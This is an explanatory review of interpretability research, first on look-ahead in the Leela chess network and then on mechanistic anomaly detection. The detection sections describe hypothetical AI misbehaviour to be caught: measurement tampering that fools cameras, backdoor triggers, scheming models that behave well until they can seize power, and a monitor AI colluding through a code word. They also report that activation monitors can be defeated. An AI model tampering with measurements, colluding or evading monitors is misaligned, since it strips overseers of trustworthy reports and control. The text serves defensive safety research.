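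In the forum version of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner distinguished look-ahead from search. Search would involve comparing several lines of play, and the paper tested only the best one. A network could look ahead without search by considering one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line looked bad. He strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence. He was surprised by how easy it was to find signs of look-ahead without understanding much about how Leela works.

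One commenter thought that even "look-ahead" was too strong a term. Leela might have learned that moving the knight to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, its escape square is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also have learned exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a pattern also depends on h4, so patching that square would hurt Leela's performance whether or not it looked ahead. The commenter argued that real look-ahead would still work on combinations unlike any in the training data.

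Jenner replied that the possibilities form a continuous spectrum. A network could learn this fact for these exact squares, for any rook checkmate along the h-file, for rook checkmates in general, and so on towards a fully general algorithm. He put Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seemed to do similar work across many different boards. The commenter answered that calculating ahead is a different kind of process from pattern recognition, however broad the pattern recognition gets. The experiments can't settle this because they show that information about a future move affects Leela's choice, but not how Leela computes that information.

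The commenter later ran a different test based on Leela's own estimate of its chance of winning. If Leela picks the first move of a forced checkmate because it has worked out the checkmate, that estimate should be high. On 1,895 composed problems with exactly one winning move, Leela got the first move right slightly more than half the time. For the checkmate problems it solved, its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40%, compared with 30% for those it missed. Jenner suspected that these problems were so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, which his own filtering was meant to prevent. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

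Another commenter hoped that similar methods could reveal whether an AI was planning a coup, by finding the future actions that justified its current ones. Jenner was cautious because chess has simple, known rules and stronger engines can supply the right continuation for training a probe, whereas in a realistic case nobody might know why the AI had acted. He added that the results couldn't even show whether Leela was really "trying" to win. He considered the project a scientific success but only mildly useful for AI safety.

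### Later studies of chess networks

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The original result about L12H12 therefore applies largely to sacrifices.

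Cruz also extended the finding by showing that L12H12 could carry information back from the fifth move too, when the same pattern of captures came later in a line. Its role therefore doesn't depend on a fixed number of moves, which fits Jenner's claim that Leela has reusable mechanisms. The seventh move seemed near the limit, since patching its square had a small effect and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network.

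Cruz also looked for signs of search in about 600 puzzles where Leela had no clear preference between two first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This is the best evidence so far that Leela compares alternative lines, but it comes from small groups of puzzles, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network, BT4, into features that are easier to interpret than its individual units. They recovered the look-ahead effect in one case study, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to the older network. They also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of Leela's top two moves and found an average overlap of 7%, so Leela seems to compute candidate moves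 largely in parallel. That could be part of a search, but separate rules of thumb for each move would give the same result, especially since Leela scores each move from that move's start and end squares.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide the most important qualification in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers found the right move and the later ones replaced it. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and got similar, though somewhat weaker, results. Removing the link in L12H12 still lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and the probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

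So Leela can represent the winning line, and that line can influence its output, yet Leela can still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found that late layers favour safer moves, while 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Finding look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong strengthens the case that look-ahead exists. But it also means that finding a mechanism isn't enough to predict what a network will do.

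*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) is less directly relevant. It studies Maia, another chess network that plays without search, and reports that the attention heads that matter for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, tend to lie in deeper layers when Maia is set to a higher skill level. Jenner and colleagues had used forks as an example of something a network could learn just from how they look on the board, so the use of deeper layers needn't involve look-ahead.

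### Planning in other networks

Jenner and colleagues cite two concurrent projects that found look-ahead in networks playing Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Language models are harder to test, because there is rarely a single correct continuation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) warns against relying on probes. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many later numbers, even though the model doesn't need to plan to produce them. The paper therefore counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a suitable lead-up to it. It credits one earlier study with causal evidence. In that study, which used rhyming couplets, changing the model's representation of the upcoming rhyme changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

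*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar standard. A feature must encode a later word, and suppressing the feature must remove that word and change the text leading up to it. The 92% probe alone wouldn't meet either standard. The patching results come closer because they show that information about the third move affects the first move, which sets up the third. They can't show that the plan causes the third move, because Leela outputs one move at a time and computes the next one from scratch from the new board.

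## Detecting when a model acts for unusual reasons

The chess work took a lot of effort to explain a small part of one network, and people still disagree about what the explanation means. Jenner's *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (April 2024) describes a goal that requires less understanding of the network. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags outputs that a model produces for different reasons than its outputs on trusted data. Trusted data are inputs on which people are confident the model behaves acceptably.

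The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on theory. Paul Christiano published it in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. Jenner came to it from his own work on abstractions and wanted a version that people could test on real networks.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is easier than making a model safe, because a detector only has to flag bad outputs as they appear and can occasionally flag harmless ones too. The hope is that every bad output has an unusual cause. Jenner emphasised causes because inputs and outputs can be so complex that people can't tell good ones from bad ones by looking.

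### The diamond and the screen

Jenner's main example is SmartVault, which he took from earlier work by ARC. An AI system controls a vault and must protect a diamond from robbers. A camera points at the diamond, and a model predicts what the camera will show after a given plan. The system chooses a plan for which the model predicts that the diamond will still be visible.

This fails if a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted image looks fine, so the system has no reason to reject a plan that lets the robber succeed, and it might even help hide the theft. This is measurement tampering, which means making a measurement look good when the thing it is meant to measure is not.

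A model that predicts the image correctly probably represents the screen internally. To simplify Jenner's version, suppose the model has a unit s that is 1 if the diamond is safe and a unit t that is 1 if a screen is showing a diamond. The image shows a diamond in either case, so the output is max(s, t).

Our trusted data consists of plans that we wrote ourselves and know involve no tampering. On these, t is always 0, so "the output equals s" explains everything the model does, even if we don't know what t is for. Suppose a robber then sets up a screen and takes the diamond, so s is 0 and t is 1. Our explanation predicts an image with no diamond, but the model predicts an image with one. Something outside the explanation must be driving the output, so we flag the plan.

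The check doesn't require knowing what s means. If we call the units 17 and 42, we can still see that the output equals unit 17 on trusted data but not on this input. Software could therefore search for a part of the network that accounts for the trusted outputs, and nobody would have to label it.

Jenner also described a case in which one AI system monitors others and reports any attempt at a coup. The others might have a code word that tells the monitor a coup is real and not a test. On trusted data, the monitor reports no problem because it has detected no bad behaviour. During a real coup, it would give the same report because of the code word, and a detector could flag the different reason.

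### The task and the methods

A MAD task consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs, some of which are anomalous. The detector's builders may look at the untrusted inputs, but they don't know which ones are anomalous. If they did, they could just train a classifier. The finished detector gives each new input a score for how anomalous it is. "Anomalous" has no accepted formal definition here, and Jenner and his collaborators thought finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem.

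One family of methods fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on trusted data and flags activations that would be very unlikely under it. The simplest choice is a Gaussian. Suppose there are two activations, both with mean zero, which vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25. The usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides each squared deviation by its variance before adding them up:

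- (4, 0) scores 16/4 + 0/0.25 = 4.
- (2, 2) scores 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17.

The second vector is shorter but much more anomalous, because the second activation rarely strays far from zero on trusted data.

Researchers can also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them, on trusted data only. It should reconstruct unfamiliar activations badly, so a large error is a warning sign. Jenner thought it was fairly unprincipled to treat activations as meaningless lists of numbers, but he expected methods that do this to be hard to beat.

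A method closer to the SmartVault example would search automatically for a circuit that explains the trusted outputs, perhaps using causal scrubbing to score candidates. It would then flag inputs where the circuit explains the output much less well. The problem is deciding which circuits to consider and how to search them efficiently.

Another option is to finetune the model on trusted data in the hope that it forgets whatever caused the bad behaviour. This is a standard defence against backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. Finetuning makes little sense for a model that behaves well throughout training and plans to act against people later, because the trusted data would just be more of the same training.

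ARC's own approach relies on heuristic arguments, which are like proofs but give a best guess that further arguments can overturn. They often start by presuming that things are independent. For example, if each of two cameras shows a diamond half the time, we would first guess that both show one at the same time a quarter of the time. If both actually show one half the time, the argument has to include a reason, such as that both cameras are looking at the same diamond. A detector could then check whether that reason still applies to a new input. In 2024 Jenner saw heuristic arguments as a source of ideas, not yet as a method to run on a benchmark.

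### Learning what a person would believe

A commenter on Jenner's introduction pointed out a serious problem. On trusted data, "the diamond is safe" and "a person watching would think the diamond is safe" are always both true. If the model's prediction depends on the second, an automatic search could find the part of the model that simulates the observer and accept it as the normal explanation. That part would still give the same answer when a screen fools the observer, so the detector would miss the tampering.

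Jenner agreed that he had glossed over this and distinguished two situations. In one, people can check for tampering if they put in enough effort. They could then collect trusted data that covers almost everything and treat anything outside it as suspicious. This would help against rare but very harmful failures.

In the other situation, the detector has to learn from easy cases and work on cases too hard for people to check. Jenner said this requires something extra, which might come from interpretability or from training the model in a way that favours the intended explanation. He was far from confident that the second option would work, because it depends on assumptions about what networks tend to learn. He made the objection more precise but did not answer it. Most of the tests below use this harder situation.

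### The research programme he proposed

Jenner published a companion post with Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. Several of their proposals are for better test problems. They wanted harder measurement tampering tasks that are still solvable in principle, and more work on recognising inputs that trigger a backdoor in a language model. They also wanted to use differences that arise naturally in ordinary models. In one of ARC's examples, a language model may write that a character screams either because it represents the character as scared or because it represents them as excited. A good detector that has seen only the first case should flag the second.

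They also proposed better stand-ins for a scheming model, one that behaves well only until it can misbehave without being caught. Researchers usually train backdoors into a model, whereas a schemer might misbehave with no previous examples of misbehavior. Other projects would use interpretability tools to build detectors, study what made a flagged input unusual, or test whether detectors still work when someone trains a model against them. One proposal was to flag a new input if any explanation fits the trusted data but fails on that input.

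They argued that MAD is easier to measure than interpretability, because a detector is either right or wrong about each test case. Few people were working on it with catastrophic risks in mind, and existing research on backdoors offered methods to borrow. But they worried that problems with known answers might be poor stand-ins for real ones. In practice, people might also have extra information that a general method ignores, such as examples of failed tampering.

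### Early tests on measurement tampering

Redwood Research had already built a benchmark for part of this problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets in which several measurements can all look good even though the desired outcome hasn't happened. In one, the desired outcome is a correct program, and the measurements are its test results. A program that should add two numbers but returns twice the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The trusted examples in this dataset are functions of at most four lines, so a detector has to generalise to longer ones.

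The other datasets involve a diamond in a simulated vault, stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target, and an artificial task about editing text. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one genuine and one fake. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

On the diamond task, four techniques beat simple baselines. On the stories, the best technique was a probe trained to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, which often means that someone tried to tamper and failed. The researchers then applied the probe to cases where every measurement looked good, but it was still far from perfect. Some probes trained to recognise success on the trusted stories did worse than guessing on the harder ones, the kind of bad generalisation the commenter had worried about. No technique helped much on the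 program task, where the underlying models were also poor at predicting the test results.

These results date from 2023 and come from small models, so they are weak evidence about what would work now. But they suggest that the most useful signal came from failed tampering, which the general MAD setup leaves out.

### "Quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many more detectors. They finetuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as well as they can when the prompt mentions a character like Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentions a character like Bob. The rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, so checking the answer isn't enough to tell which method the model used.

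The researchers trained the detectors on Alice-like prompts with questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, then tested them on both kinds of prompt with questions from the hardest quarter. An earlier version of the task used only two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each kind and kept the names in the test separate from those in the trusted data, which usually made the task harder.

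Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. A method that EleutherAI credits to Jenner had the best average for Mistral, 0.94, and averaged 0.79 for Llama. It finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, so it needs a batch of unlabelled test examples. That makes it less suitable for catching a catastrophic action the first time it happens.

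Detector performance varied widely between tasks. On the five arithmetic datasets, the average over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97, and the best detectors were almost perfect. On a dataset for classifying text as positive or negative, the averages were 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, about the same as guessing, even though both models had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought MAD might already be useful when the stakes are low, but would need better detectors and better tests for high-stakes uses.

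The results were also disappointing for the "mechanistic" part of the idea. Some detectors used estimates of how much the output would change if researchers altered different parts of the network, which should reveal more about causes than activations alone. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that these detectors didn't consistently beat simple ones based only on activations, the "unprincipled" baselines that Jenner had expected to be hard to beat. Combining the two kinds of information didn't help either.

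### A different signal

Later papers that Jenner co-wrote found that monitors based on activations can fail under deliberate attempts to defeat them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't use activations. They make many copies of a model, each with small changes to its weights, and compare how the changes affect performance on different inputs. If the model relies on the same mechanism for two inputs, a change that damages that mechanism should hurt performance on both.

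Suppose four copies of the model have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If their errors on a new picture are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, and the model probably handles the two pictures in the same way. If the errors are 5, 1, 1 and 5, the correlation is 0. The detector averages these correlations over the trusted examples and flags inputs whose average is low. It measures error against the original model's output, so it doesn't need the right answer for the new input.

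The method did very well on backdoors, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in the main tests. In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on this task, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance.

For image models, the researchers used a score that rewards stopping an attack and penalises lost accuracy, where doing nothing scores 0.5. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The advantage shrank to 0.63 against 0.59 when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the answers.

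This is the strongest result so far for a general MAD method, though the method takes much more computation than reading activations. The result also relies mostly on backdoors that researchers inserted. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must use weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would reveal it. This is plausible for a backdoor but less clear for a scheming model, which might use the same planning and knowledge of the world for both good and bad behaviour.

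### Doubts about ARC's version

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, criticised its plans in a 2025 post also called *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. He thought a detector would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data. Matolcsi doubted that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude tampering. His colleagues agreed that some strange but harmless events would set off a detector based only on examples, but they expected this to happen less often than he did. He thought even an unfamiliar drill might set it off.

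ARC proposed detecting tampering by its fragility. If you remove half the steps from an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If you do the same to a plan to fool the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Redwood's best technique on the stories used a similar clue.

Matolcsi liked the idea but gave a counterexample in which the robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is honestly defending them. Removing half the AI's defences would make the cameras show conflicting images, so the test would flag an honest plan. ARC had no solution to this.

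He was also sceptical about an easier problem that ARC often studied. In this problem, a slow, trusted model defines the right answer, and the detector must flag inputs where a faster model would answer differently. In his example, the slow model plays chess by searching every line, and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the exhaustive search. The studies of Leela give this doubt some support, since it has taken several papers just to show that a network looks a few moves ahead.

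Jenner's last objection was that a scheming model may behave well in training and later betray people for the same reason, that each action helps it gain power. He had raised this problem in his introduction. He answered that "it is pursuing its goals" is too shallow an explanation, and that a good one would also include why this particular output serves those goals. During a takeover, the explanation should include the model's belief that it can now succeed.

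Christiano's original post has a related answer, based on what makes the outputs vary. In training, a schemer's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. In a betrayal, that decision changes. Both answers describe what a good explanation should contain, but not how to find one.

ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers, and one of its researchers replied that false positives in MAD were among the objections that worried them most. ARC has since made MAD an optional part of its plan, and it is "mostly on the back burner". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher there, describes trying to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then training the model to lower that estimate. The researcher adds that nobody has turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and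 that they couldn't begin to explain how it would work.

Christiano is more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about becoming its executive director again, he still expects explanations of a model's behaviour to help researchers train it to produce good results for the right reasons. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this use of explanations recently because the main obstacle is probably finding them at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding such explanations automatically.
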